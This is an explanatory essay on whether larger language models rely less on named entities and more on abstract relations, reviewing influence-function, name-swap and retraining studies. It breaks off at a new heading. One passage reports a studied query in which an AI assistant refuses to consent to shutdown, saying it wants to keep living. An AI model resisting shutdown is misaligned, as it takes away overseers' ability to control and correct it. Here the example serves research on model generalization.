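# Do more capable language models rely less on specific entities and more on abstract relations?

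## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. They train on enormous collections of books, web pages and other writing, and learn both facts about particular things (Nairobi is in Kenya, a certain company makes cars) and patterns that hold across many things (a capital lies in the country it governs, a firm that breaks promises loses customers). Researchers disagree about how the balance between the two changes as models improve.

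One account is that a weak model depends heavily on particular people, places and companies because it has little else to base its output on. On this account, a more capable model uses relations among abstract concepts, so the particular name matters less. Because the same abstract relations appear in every subject, any slant the model absorbed from its training text would too. The rival view is that more capable models store more information about everything, including particular people and companies, and that their associations with those names also grow stronger.

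Testing this claim requires defining three terms. An *entity* is a particular named thing, such as a person, country or company. An *abstract relation* is a pattern that holds across many entities, such as "is the capital of" or "broke a promise to". An *inherited bias* is a systematic tendency in a model's outputs that comes from its pretraining text, the large general collection that developers first train it on.

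The account contains three claims. The first, *abstraction*, is that larger or more capable models make more use of abstract relations. The second, *displacement*, is that they rely less on entities as a result. The third, *spread*, is that inherited biases therefore appear on topics and entities beyond those in the text the models learned them from. No single study tests all three.

The idea of a shift from objects to relations is older than language models. Developmental psychologists use the term "relational shift" for the change from matching scenes by the objects in them, as young children tend to do, to matching them by the pattern the objects form, as adults tend to do. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the psychologists' test to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each model is given two pictures that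 share a nonsense name, "XXX". Both might show, for example, a small shape, a large one and another small one. The model then picks which of two new pictures is also an XXX. One keeps the size pattern with new shapes, and the other reuses the old shapes but breaks the pattern. In Google's Gemma-4 family, the rate of relational choices rose from 26.3% in the smallest model to 100% in the largest.

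That result clearly shows abstraction increasing with model size, but it is weaker evidence of displacement than it seems. The objects are coloured shapes, which don't have reputations as people or companies do. The test also forces a choice between object and pattern, so the result alone cannot show whether the larger models stopped representing the objects or only gave the pattern more weight.

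### Prediction, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, −log *p* is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so confident mistakes carry a large penalty.

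In *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024), Philip Resnik defines a language model's quality as how closely it approximates the true distribution of the language. Human-written text contains prejudice, so a model that reproduced the text perfectly would reproduce the prejudice too. The published version of this position paper, Resnik (2025), goes further and argues that harmful biases inevitably result from how developers now design these models.

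Knowledge of both entities and relations improves prediction. To continue "The capital of Kenya is", a model needs a fact about Kenya. To continue "The capital of Zorvia is Melk, so the government of Zorvia sits in", it needs to know what a capital is but nothing about Zorvia, which is fictional. The cross-entropy penalty does not require the model to give up one kind of knowledge for the other, although a network with few parameters may not have room for much of either. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) notes that language models show reasoning-like behaviour from training on prediction alone, without further fine-tuning.

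The computation runs through layers of simple units. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of connectionist networks, each unit calculates an activation value from the values it receives and passes the result to the units it connects to. Each connection has a positive or negative weight that sets its strength. These weights make up most of a model's parameters and stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

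Modern language models use a design called the transformer. As *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) describes it, the model associates each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. A mechanism called attention lets the model retrieve information from earlier tokens. After several layers, the vector for "Beth" in "Alice has daughter Beth" can therefore carry information about Alice and motherhood as well as the name. When researchers talk about what a model "represents", they usually mean something they can find in these vectors.

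### Distributed is not the same as abstract

In a *local* representation, a network uses one computing element, or unit, for each entity (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986, *Distributed Representations*). The main alternative is a *distributed* representation, in which many units encode each concept and each unit helps encode many concepts. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, uses distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern of activity across the network.

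A code can be distributed without being abstract, and some of the account's appeal comes from confusing the two. Suppose a network represents four companies with three units, using the codes (1,1,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,1). This code is distributed because each company activates at least two units and each unit is active for three companies. But the codes are arbitrary, so the three companies that activate the first unit need not have anything else in common, and the network encodes nothing about companies in general. Conversely, a single unit that activates whenever a text describes a broken promise, whoever broke it, is abstract but local, because one unit represents one concept.

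Real networks do contain arbitrary overlaps. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observe that neural networks often pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes two ideas within the term "distributed representation". *Composition* means that a network builds its code for a thing out of meaningful parts, so that the codes for a red circle and a red square have something in common. *Superposition* means that codes overlap because the network is storing more concepts than it has units. Olah points out that the two have very different consequences for generalization. What a network learns about red circles can carry over to red squares if both use the same code for red. If two concepts only share storage space, there is no such reason to expect a bias about one to affect the other. So the spread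 claim requires *shared representations*, internal patterns of activity that the model uses for many different inputs, and requires that they be shared because those inputs have something meaningful in common.

Researchers often look for such patterns as *features*, directions in a network's activations that correspond to identifiable properties of the input. On the simplest picture, which Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, set out before questioning it, an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature vectors:

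x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is a feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is present. The number of features, m, can exceed the number of dimensions of x, as it does in superposition. The scheme still works as long as few features are present at once and their directions are nearly at right angles.

A plain sum of vectors stores sets well but relations poorly. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector gives the same total whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara is perched on the duck. The same problem arises with "Company A sued Company B" and "Company B sued Company A." Finding abstract features inside a model is therefore not enough to establish abstraction in the sense used here, which also requires the model to keep track of which entity fills which role.

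### Why none of the claims implies the next

Start with the step from abstraction to displacement. A simplified model in *Structural Abstraction as an Inductive Bias for Non-Stationary Language Model Training* (2026) makes the gap easy to see. It splits the representation of a text x into two terms:

φ(x) = φᵣ(r) + φₑ(e₁, …, eₖ)

The term φᵣ encodes what all examples of a relational pattern have in common, and φₑ encodes what is specific to the entities e₁ to eₖ in this example. In the equation, φᵣ can strengthen during training without φₑ shrinking. Strengthening φᵣ would require φₑ to shrink only under an outside constraint, such as a fixed network capacity.

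The equation is an idealization, but Qin and colleagues found something like it in working models. They gave models short puzzles such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships the text didn't state. Models above roughly ten billion parameters could answer, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. Internally, the models added a representation of the relational structure to a representation of each entity's identity. Such a model can handle unfamiliar names while still representing which entity is which.

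*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a milder example of abstract domains gaining without physical ones losing. As LLaMA-3 models grew from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, the geometry of their concepts improved a great deal in abstract domains (events, cognition) and modestly in physical ones (animals, plants, food). The paper interprets this as evidence that larger models allocate more capacity to abstract structure. That may be right, but the physical domains improved too, and all of these domains are general categories rather than named individuals.

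Low reliance on specific entities also does not prove that a model has abstracted, because a model that has found no pattern at all can show it too. In the picture test, the two smallest InternVL3 models performed at chance, favoring neither the object match nor the relational match.

The step from displacement to spread is weaker still, because it depends on where the bias is. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes *entity bias* as arising from spurious correlations in the training data between mentions of an entity and some characteristic. In one of its examples, a model links Switzerland with the relation "countries of residence" even when the sentence doesn't mention that relation, because the two often occurred together in training. Displacement would reduce this kind of bias, since a model that relied less on the name "Switzerland" would make the mistake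 less often.

Relying more on relations and less on specific entities would help a model extend a bias to new cases only if the bias were attached to a relation. Suppose the training text treats employees who report wrongdoing as disloyal. A model that learned this bias as "reporting your employer is disloyal" could apply it to any employer in any country, including ones it had never read about. Whether training produces biases in that form is a separate empirical question, because a model could rely heavily on neutral relations such as "is the capital of" without learning biased ones.

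A broad bias can also arise without displacement. A bias against one country will appear in stories about its banks, courts and football team because they all involve that country. A bias can also be broad because the training text was slanted on many subjects separately, without spreading from one to another. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation* (2024) cites an earlier finding by Faisal and Anastasopoulos that models of different sizes all embed more accurate geography for countries of the Global North. That bias covers many places, and may exist simply because people have written more about some places than others.

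### Capability and scale

The claim is about more *capable* models, but most of the evidence compares *larger* ones. Capability is how well a model performs across tasks. Scale is its parameter count and, where developers state them, the amount of training data and computation. Scale is a convenient proxy for capability because it is easy to look up, but it is imperfect and can be a very poor proxy on abstract material.

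*When Does Bigger Help?* (2026) tested models on extracting relations between concepts from several specialist domains. In materials data science, which the study singles out as highly abstract, moving from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to one about 150 times larger, with 122 billion, barely raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs to 100%), from 1.22% to 1.27%. In the biomedical domains, however, larger models did consistently better.

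*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how models and people characterize the same words. On abstract words, the best models' answers had a correlation of about 0.36 with people's, compared with about 0.91 between people. Across the 21 models studied, there was no steady trend with parameter count, and smaller models occasionally did better than much larger ones. The study measured resemblance to people rather than skill, and an abstract word like "justice" is not a relation. Still, the result is not what we would expect if abstraction came automatically with more parameters.

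Exploratory analyses in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) suggest that properties related to training and to a model's problem-solving strategy may predict performance on the paper's tests of abstraction better than scale does. In the picture test, for example, Claude-Haiku-4.5's rate of relational choices rose from 43% to 100% when Minegishi and colleagues asked it to reason step by step before answering, with no change to its parameters. Post-training, the training after pretraining that shapes how a model answers, can also change what a model does without changing its size.

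Even within one model family, the rate of relational choices does not always rise steadily with size. InternVL3 with 8 billion parameters made the relational choice only 28.9% of the time, less often than the smaller versions, which performed at chance. The 38-billion-parameter version reached 100%. A researcher who tested only the models up to 8 billion parameters would have concluded that scale promotes object matching.

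Comparisons within a model family are better evidence about the effect of scale, because data and training method vary least there. A comparison between two companies' products changes size, data and post-training at once, so it can show that the more capable model behaves differently but not why.

### Four kinds of evidence

Training-data attribution estimates which training texts most affected a given output. The best-known method uses influence functions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended them to models of up to 52 billion parameters. Attribution can show whether the most influential texts share the output's wording or only its theme, but not whether the output would change if the prompt named a different person.

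Studies of a network's activations can show that it carries information about a relation. If researchers intervene on those activations, they can also show that the network uses this information. It is difficult to rule out other ways the network could reach the same answer.

Minegishi and colleagues' work on the picture test provides both correlational and causal evidence. They first measured how similar the vectors for the different pictures were at each layer. In the larger Qwen3.5 models they examined, early layers grouped pictures by their objects and later layers grouped them by their pattern. This evidence is correlational because the grouping might have had no effect on the answer. They then switched off the three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to relational choices in a Gemma-4 model. The model's direct answers fell to chance,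 which is causal evidence that those heads mattered. When the model reasoned step by step with the same heads still off, it returned to 100%.

Wattenberg and Viégas raise a related difficulty, citing several reports of systems in which the vector that best predicts a behaviour differs from the one that best controls it. A researcher who finds a "company reputation" direction and removes it may see the ratings barely change.

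Name-swapping experiments replace one entity's name with another and leave the rest of the input unchanged. The resulting change in output is the *entity effect*, which Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) measured in a very large audit in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. A swap can show how much a name changes the output when the facts stay the same, but not whether the model used an abstract relation or telltale words such as "collapsed" to handle those facts.

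In fine-tuning experiments, researchers train a model further on a narrow set of examples and then test it on other subjects. This is the most direct way to test whether what a model learns about one subject spreads to others, because the researchers know exactly what they taught it. It cannot show that biases from pretraining spread in the same way, because a few thousand examples that all push in one direction are unlike the mixed and contradictory text of pretraining.

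Each method thus tests mainly one part of the account, and the studies use different models and tasks. No one has tested all the parts on the same model, so an argument for the whole account has to combine results from different models.

### Absolute and relative reliance on entities

Displacement is also ambiguous in a way that better experiments will not resolve. To "rely less on entities" can mean that names affect the output less, or that they account for a smaller share of the total influence on it.

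In a hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, two models read short news items about a company and rate its credibility from −1 to 1. Experimenters first change the company's name and keep its conduct fixed. Then they keep the name and change the conduct, for example from honouring a contract to breaking it.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating when the name changes | 0.20 | 0.25 |
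| Change in rating when the conduct changes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Sum of the two changes | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Name's share of the sum | 40% | about 24% |

The large model relies more on the entity in absolute terms, because the entity effect rises from 0.20 to 0.25, but less in relative terms, because the name's share falls from 40% to about 24%. The share falls because the response to conduct grows much more than the response to the name.

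If E is the entity effect and C the effect of conduct, the name's share is E / (E + C), which falls whenever C grows by a larger factor than E. Here C grew by a factor of about 2.7 and E by 1.25. With an entity effect of 0.25, any conduct effect above 0.375 would have brought the share under 40%. A model that gets better at reading evidence will therefore tend to show relative displacement even if names also influence it somewhat more.

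The relevant sense depends on what the reader wants to know. A company whose name lowers its ratings will care about the absolute figure, because for identical conduct the name now lowers its rating by 0.25 instead of 0.20. Someone who wants to predict ratings across a large, varied set of news items will care more about the share. Both can cite the same experiment without making an arithmetical mistake, the company to show that larger models are more biased about entities and the forecaster to show that they depend on entities less.

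The relative figure also depends more on the experimenters' choices, because it varies with how drastic a change of conduct they test. If they had compared a late delivery with a punctual one, the large model's rating might have moved by only 0.25, and the name's share would have been 50%. Adding the two effects also assumes that they do not interact, but a name might well matter more when the conduct is ambiguous. The absolute figure depends on the experimenters' choices too, though less so, because some pairs of names differ in reputation far more than others.

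Published scores may be scaled differently. Elbouanani and colleagues divide each entity's deviation by the standard deviation across all entities on the same sentence, so their scores are relative to the differences among names rather than to the effect of changing the facts. A study that measures only raw entity effects at several model sizes can refute displacement in the absolute sense. To test the relative sense, experimenters also have to change the facts and measure how much the same outputs change.

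## The view that larger models generalize from abstract relations

The picture test showed that larger models choose abstract patterns more often, but it could not show which training texts led to those answers. Training-data attribution tries to identify those texts, and it provides the strongest evidence for abstraction. When Grosse and colleagues compared models of different sizes, they found that the texts that influenced a small model's answer tended to share its words, while those that influenced a large model's answer tended to share its theme. How strongly this supports abstraction depends on what influence functions, the attribution method they used, actually measure.

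### From a counterfactual to a formula

An influence function estimates how much more or less likely a model would have been to give a particular answer if developers had added one more text to its training set. The method comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Retraining the model once for every text would measure the effect directly, but this would take too much computation for a large language model, so influence functions estimate it from the finished model instead.

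Let θ stand for all the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on a text z, which is the cross-entropy penalty added up over the tokens. Training on N texts looks for the parameters θ* that make the average loss as small as possible. Now give one extra text, zₘ, a small weight ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(zₘ, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives back the original model, and setting it to 1/N adds one full copy of the text. At a minimum, the slope of this whole expression is zero in every direction. It must stay zero as ε grows, so the parameters have to shift by exactly enough to cancel the pull of the extra text. Differentiating that condition gives the size of the shift:

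dθ*/dε at ε = 0 = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ*)

The last term, the training gradient, lists how the loss on the new text would change with each parameter. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ*. Multiplying by the inverse of H divides the gradient by the curvature in each direction, so the parameters move less in directions where a small change would do more harm to performance on the rest of the training set.

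The mean of a list of numbers is a simple example, because it is the single parameter θ that minimizes the average of ½(θ − z)². If nine numbers have a mean of 4 and we add a tenth, 14, the training gradient is 4 − 14 = −10, the curvature is 1 and ε is 1/9. The formula therefore predicts that the mean will rise by 10/9, or about 1.11. It actually rises by 1, from 4 to 5. The formula is a straight-line approximation, and its error in this example shrinks as the list gets longer and each number has less effect on the mean.

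To get from parameters to outputs, researchers choose a *query*, which consists of a prompt and a completion. They define f(θ) as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that completion after that prompt. The influence of the text on the query is then

I(zₘ) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ*)

This multiplies, from left to right, the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training gradient. A text scores highly when learning it would change the parameters in much the same way as learning the completion would. That can happen because the two share words, or because they express a similar idea in different words and the network processes both with the same weights. The second possibility is why researchers can use the method to study abstraction.

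An influence score of 1 means that adding one copy of the text would raise the log-probability of the completion by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. A score of 0.1 means the probability would rise by about 10%.

### What the estimate measures in a real network

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers. It represents each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and the other for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the exact table would have 16 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have 17 million in total.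 A final step corrects the curvature along the main directions of the approximation.

They also treated the attention mechanism as fixed and calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token's vector separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters.

A second obstacle is that calculating a gradient for every text in the pretraining collection would take as much computation as pretraining. One shortcut is to preselect 10,000 texts that share words with the query, but this hides the cases in which a model generalizes between texts with different wording. For most of their analyses, Grosse and colleagues instead compressed the query gradients so that many queries could share one pass over at least 10 million unfiltered passages, each 512 tokens long. These passages are a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some texts more influential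 than those they found.

The derivation also assumes that training reached a single best θ*. In practice, many settings of the parameters fit the data about equally well, in which case H may have no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Following earlier work by Bae and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues therefore reinterpret the estimate as the effect of adjusting the finished network to fit one more text slightly better, with penalties for changing its outputs on the training data and for moving its parameters. The formula is the same except that G + λI replaces H, where G is a version of the Hessian with no negative curvature and λ is a small positive number that guarantees an inverse.

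The estimate thus measures how a finished model would respond to a small change, which can differ from how the model would have turned out with other training data. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganizations of a network's representations during training. This limits its use as evidence about abstraction, because a network might first learn cases separately and later merge them into a general pattern. An influence function would reflect the merged pattern but not reveal which texts caused the merger. It can still indicate whether the finished model treats two texts as similar.

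They checked accuracy against this nudged target. EK-FAC matched it about as well as an older, much slower method did, both in small networks and in a language model with 810 million parameters. They did not compare the estimates with actual retraining, and they did not check accuracy on the 52-billion-parameter model, where they needed a further approximation to save memory.

### From shared phrases to shared themes

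The study covered four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of the queries came from conversations with an AI assistant. In the "shutdown" query, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says that it enjoys living and learning and wants to continue.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had become used to "existing" under their own authority. Another argued that an Israeli governing coalition had no right to "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which Hal, a ship's lonely computer,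 asks the crew why they have to leave. The second most influential described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

The "trade" query shows the same contrast. In it, a user proposes that the assistant's "helpfulness module" and "harmlessness module" take turns making concessions, and the assistant replies that this would encourage "a race to the bottom". The small model's top text was a complaint about parody and misinformation that happened to contain that phrase. The large model's was an article about designing a cleaning robot's objectives so that it does no damage while it explores.

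The complaint scored 0.681 and the robot article scored 0.126. By this estimate, one extra copy of the complaint would almost double the small model's probability of giving the assistant's answer, while one extra copy of the robot article would raise the large model's probability by about 13%. The paper prints scores at both sizes for seven queries, five of which appear here, and the large model's text has the lower score in all seven.

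| Query | Text shown for 810 million parameters | Text shown for 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the trade between modules | Complaint containing "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | Designing a cleaning robot's objectives (0.126) |
| A joke answer about Canada's prime minister | Nickelback's Grammy nomination (2.570) | Mock news about border controls between townships (0.096) |
| A sum about selling clips to friends | Lawsuit over clips on an elevator (0.411) | Explanation of how to average numbers of friends (0.081) |
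| A plan for making paperclips | The word "paper" repeated over and over (0.910) | Essay on machines becoming self-aware (0.075) |
| How economists measure inflation | Textbook passage on the Consumer Price Index (0.122) | Study notes on GDP and price indices (0.055) |

The joke about Canada is the example closest to the displacement claim, because its keywords include the name of an entity. A user who claims to have a rare illness asks for false information, and the assistant answers that Justin Bieber is prime minister and has made Nickelback the official government band. The small model's top 50 training texts all contained keywords from the query, such as "Nickelback", so the band's name was one of the main links between those texts and the model's answer. The large model's top 50 included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures, which were linked to its answer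 by their style of humour.

Translation provides evidence that doesn't depend on judging whether two texts share a theme. For each model size, Grosse and colleagues took the ten English texts that most influenced the shutdown query. They then translated the query into Korean and Turkish and measured the same texts' influence on the translations. They repeated this with a second query. The English texts had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size, even though English and Korean text share hardly any tokens.

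### How far the examples go

Most of these comparisons are qualitative. Grosse and colleagues read the texts and described what they had in common with the query, rather than scoring them for abstractness and plotting the scores against model size. They also did not always show the top-ranked text. For the sum about clips, they skipped five of the small model's texts that only repeated words such as "add", and showed the large model's second-ranked text. Statements about the top 20 or top 50 texts as a whole are therefore better evidence than the single passages in the table.

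They also excluded texts whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, but they could not tell whether such influence was real or an error of the method. If some of it was real, the filter removed cases of word matching, which would make both models seem to rely more on abstract relations than they do.

Another problem with the smaller models is that the assistant that wrote the answers ran on a model larger than any of the four studied. The method may therefore be finding what would make the 810-million-parameter model more likely to give an answer it would rarely have given by itself. Its own typical answers might have had more sensible sources.

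The shift from words to themes was also much weaker for facts. For simple factual queries, such as how economists measure inflation, the top 100 texts often contained the information needed to answer them at every model size. For famous quotations, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the top 100 contained nearly identical passages at every size. Larger models still depend on texts that state the fact or contain the quotation, so these results do not suggest that abstraction has replaced specific knowledge.

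The layer-by-layer results support the same point within a single model. Averaged over many queries, influence in the 52-billion-parameter model was spread almost evenly across the layers. But it was concentrated in the upper layers for facts and memorized quotations, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. When Grosse and colleagues counted only influence through the middle third of the layers, they generally found the most abstract connections. For the inflation query, the top text from the middle third discussed trade deficits, personal spending and consumer confidence without naming the Consumer Price Index. The upper and lower thirds each gave texts that did name it, so the model drew on both the exact name and the general topic for the same query.

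The answers also drew on many texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. In the 52-billion-parameter model, none of the eight plotted queries had a single text with an influence above 1. This is evidence against copying from one source, but it does not by itself show abstraction, because thousands of texts can contain the same phrase.

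### The order of words

The most surprising limit on this generalization is its sensitivity to word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and estimated how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Rewordings had a strong influence as long as the name came after the description, but "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less. Its remaining influence did not change when they deleted the description and left only the name, so the model had learned nothing about the relation from the reversed sentence.

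Translation behaved similarly. Texts with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations strongly influenced a query asking for a Mandarin translation. Swapping the order in one such text reduced its influence from 0.116 to 0.030, little more than the 0.020 of a text with the Mandarin alone. The pattern held across model sizes.

They suggest this happens because a transformer represents the words it has already read in its lower layers and works out its exact prediction in its upper layers. Reading "Zorald Pfaff" and predicting "Zorald Pfaff" would therefore use different weights, so learning one would not necessarily carry over to the other. Someone who understood the relation "was the first president of" could use it in either direction, but models that generalize across languages and styles can evidently still store a particular fact in only one. However, full training might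 connect the two directions in a way that an influence function does not capture.

### Procedures and facts

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024), a later study, compared factual recall with reasoning in two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It ranked documents from 2.5 billion tokens of their pretraining text by their influence on the models' answers to three kinds of simple mathematical problem and a set of factual questions.

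Each factual question depended on a mostly different set of documents, but a document that influenced the answer to one mathematical problem often had a similar influence on other problems of the same kind. If the models had been looking up answers, a problem with new numbers should have needed different documents. The top documents for the reasoning questions often demonstrated how to reach a solution with a formula or code. The researchers call this *procedural knowledge* and conclude that the models' approach to reasoning is more like a general strategy put together from many documents than like retrieval.

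Similarity of influence across questions is stronger evidence of abstraction than a striking pair of examples, because it can be calculated without deciding what any document is about. But it could also have a shallower explanation. Problems of the same kind share a similar layout as well as a similar method, so a document full of equations might help with all of them because of its layout.

The study offers limited evidence for displacement because it mainly compares types of question, whereas displacement is a claim about weaker and stronger models. Arithmetic problems also give a model few entities to rely on. If anything, Ruis and colleagues found that the same models use both kinds of knowledge, drawing on general procedures for mathematics and on different documents for different facts.

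### A test by retraining

All these results assume that high-scoring texts have the property that matters. The texts might instead share some other feature with the query that tends to occur alongside that property. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing data and retraining.

They chose a property, such as the use of reflexive pronouns in "The boy hurt himself", and trained one model on the full collection and another on the same collection without the sentences that had the property. They then tested both models on a correct sentence and an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". If only the model trained on the full collection preferred the correct sentence, the removed sentences were probably the reason, so a working influence function should rank them near the top.

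The GPT-2-type models had about 125 million or 356 million parameters and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Removing the sentences usually had a clear effect on grammar. For example, with 5.6 billion training tokens, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which need a negative or similar context, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers compared three approximations of the Hessian. K-FAC, a close relative of Grosse and colleagues' method, did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts. For each property, the table gives the share of the best method's top ten texts that had that property. The grammar results come from the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

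| Property | Share of top ten texts with the property |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Words needing a negative or similar context ("I'm not playing anymore") | 51% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% |
| Facts, general collection | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

In the grammar tests, most of the remaining texts were still relevant because they contained part of the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "The boy hurt himself", since both require a masculine word that refers back to the boy. Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influential texts are relevant on average but often lack the exact property under study.

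Keyword search sometimes did as well as the influence methods or better. It found reflexive sentences every time and matched the best influence method on word order in questions, though it did worse on the other properties. Sindlinger and colleagues also subtracted each text's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one, which most studies do not do. Without the subtraction, the influence methods did substantially worse on reflexives and on words like "anymore". Grosse and colleagues' main comparisons had no incorrect version to subtract.

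Among the texts that did have the right grammatical property, Sindlinger and colleagues counted how many used the same key word as the test sentence. With 5.6 billion training tokens, the share was 96.3% for reflexives and 98.7% for word order in questions. A sentence with "himself" thus got its support almost entirely from other sentences with "himself" rather than from sentences with "themselves". More training did not change this in a consistent direction. Between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, the share fell from 99.0% to 96.3% for reflexives but rose from 69.5% to 79.0% for words like "anymore".

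### Facts and single names

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues treated the property as a relation between two entities, such as Paris being the capital of France. They removed every sentence that named both entities. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless that entity was very common in the collection.

In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten texts under K-FAC named both entities, while 66% named just one, as in a sentence about Paris that didn't mention France. A small share contained the relation but not the right pair of entities, for example "capital of" alongside Germany.

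This result is only partly evidence that small models rely on entities, because the number has more than one cause. Sentences that mention one entity are much more common than sentences that mention both, and they may influence the model's answer by making "Paris" more likely for any question about a capital. The researchers also rescaled every gradient to the same length, which gives extra weight to a name in a very short text. About 22% of the top texts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

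The retraining results suggest that facts are also hard to isolate. The full Wikipedia model answered 659 of 3,221 test facts correctly. The filtered model still got 398 of those right, along with 158 that the full model had missed. Some sentences may have escaped the filter because they used unfamiliar forms of a name, and some answers may come from related facts or from a general tendency to favour common answers. The attribution test used only facts that the full model knew and the filtered one did not, but its standard was still strict. It counted a text as a hit only if the text named both entities, although the filter had also removed many sentences that named just one.

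### Does attribution find causes or correlates?

The shutdown query shows how the objection applies to the larger models. The scene with Hal is about loneliness and separation, but it also contains the words "I enjoy working with human beings", and the assistant's answer contains "I enjoy living and learning". The scene and the query are also both conversations between a person and a machine. Either similarity could explain part of the score without any general notion of wanting to survive. The passage about the man in the desert is harder to explain this way, though a reader looking for a common theme can find one in most pairs of dramatic texts.

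Sindlinger and colleagues cite Kowal and colleagues, who found that the standard influence score tends to pick out texts connected with generic concepts in a query rather than with the specific trait under study. So the score might have picked out the article about the cleaning robot because it is about AI and harm, not because it argues against trading one goal for another.

The best reply to this objection is that Grosse and colleagues applied the same general method to small and large models and got different kinds of text, a difference the objection would have to explain. Even if every high-scoring text shares only a correlate with the query, the correlates changed from strings like "continue existing" in small models to topics and genres in large ones, which are more abstract. The translation results are also hard to explain by shared wording. This reply would fail if the method's errors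 changed with model size, which is possible because the method used an extra approximation on the largest model and its accuracy was not checked there.

The retraining study does not settle the question for large models. Its largest model had fewer than half the parameters of Grosse and colleagues' smallest, so if abstraction increases with model size, we would expect it to rely heavily on exact words and single names. The two teams also used different versions of the method. In a small comparison on 16 pairs of sentences per grammatical property, Grosse and colleagues' way of compressing query gradients gave rankings that agreed only moderately, and sometimes poorly, with those from the alternatives. However, it was at most six percentage points worse than the best alternative at finding the right texts.

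Sindlinger and colleagues describe the study by Grosse and colleagues in two ways. In their review of past work, they present it as showing that surface features drive influence, which fits the results for the 810-million-parameter model and for word order. When they discuss whether their own results would hold at larger scale, they cite Grosse and colleagues' own conclusion that larger models consistently generalize at a more abstract level.

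The attribution studies together make it likely that larger models generalize more across wording, style and language, but they are much weaker evidence that these models rely less on names. The one striking example of this, the shift from Nickelback to satire, comes from a request for a joke. On plain factual questions, the large models still drew on texts that contained the answer. The 66% figure for single names comes from a model with 356 million parameters, and the count would have to be repeated in much larger models to show whether the figure falls with size.

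## The view that knowledge of particular entities grows with capability

In the attribution studies, even the larger models answered factual questions by drawing on texts that contained the answers. On the rival view, this is unavoidable, because no model can predict much of human writing without learning about particular people, places and companies. General knowledge might narrow a university's opening date to the last 500 years. If a model assigns equal probability to all 500 years, its cross-entropy loss on the correct one is ln 500, or about 6.2. A model that has learned the year has almost no loss. Training therefore rewards learning the year, and a larger model has room to do so for more universities.

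If this view is right, more capable models do not replace stored facts about specific entities with abstract relations. They could still rely less on those facts, since a model might store a company's whole history and not use it when rating a news story.

### How much room facts need

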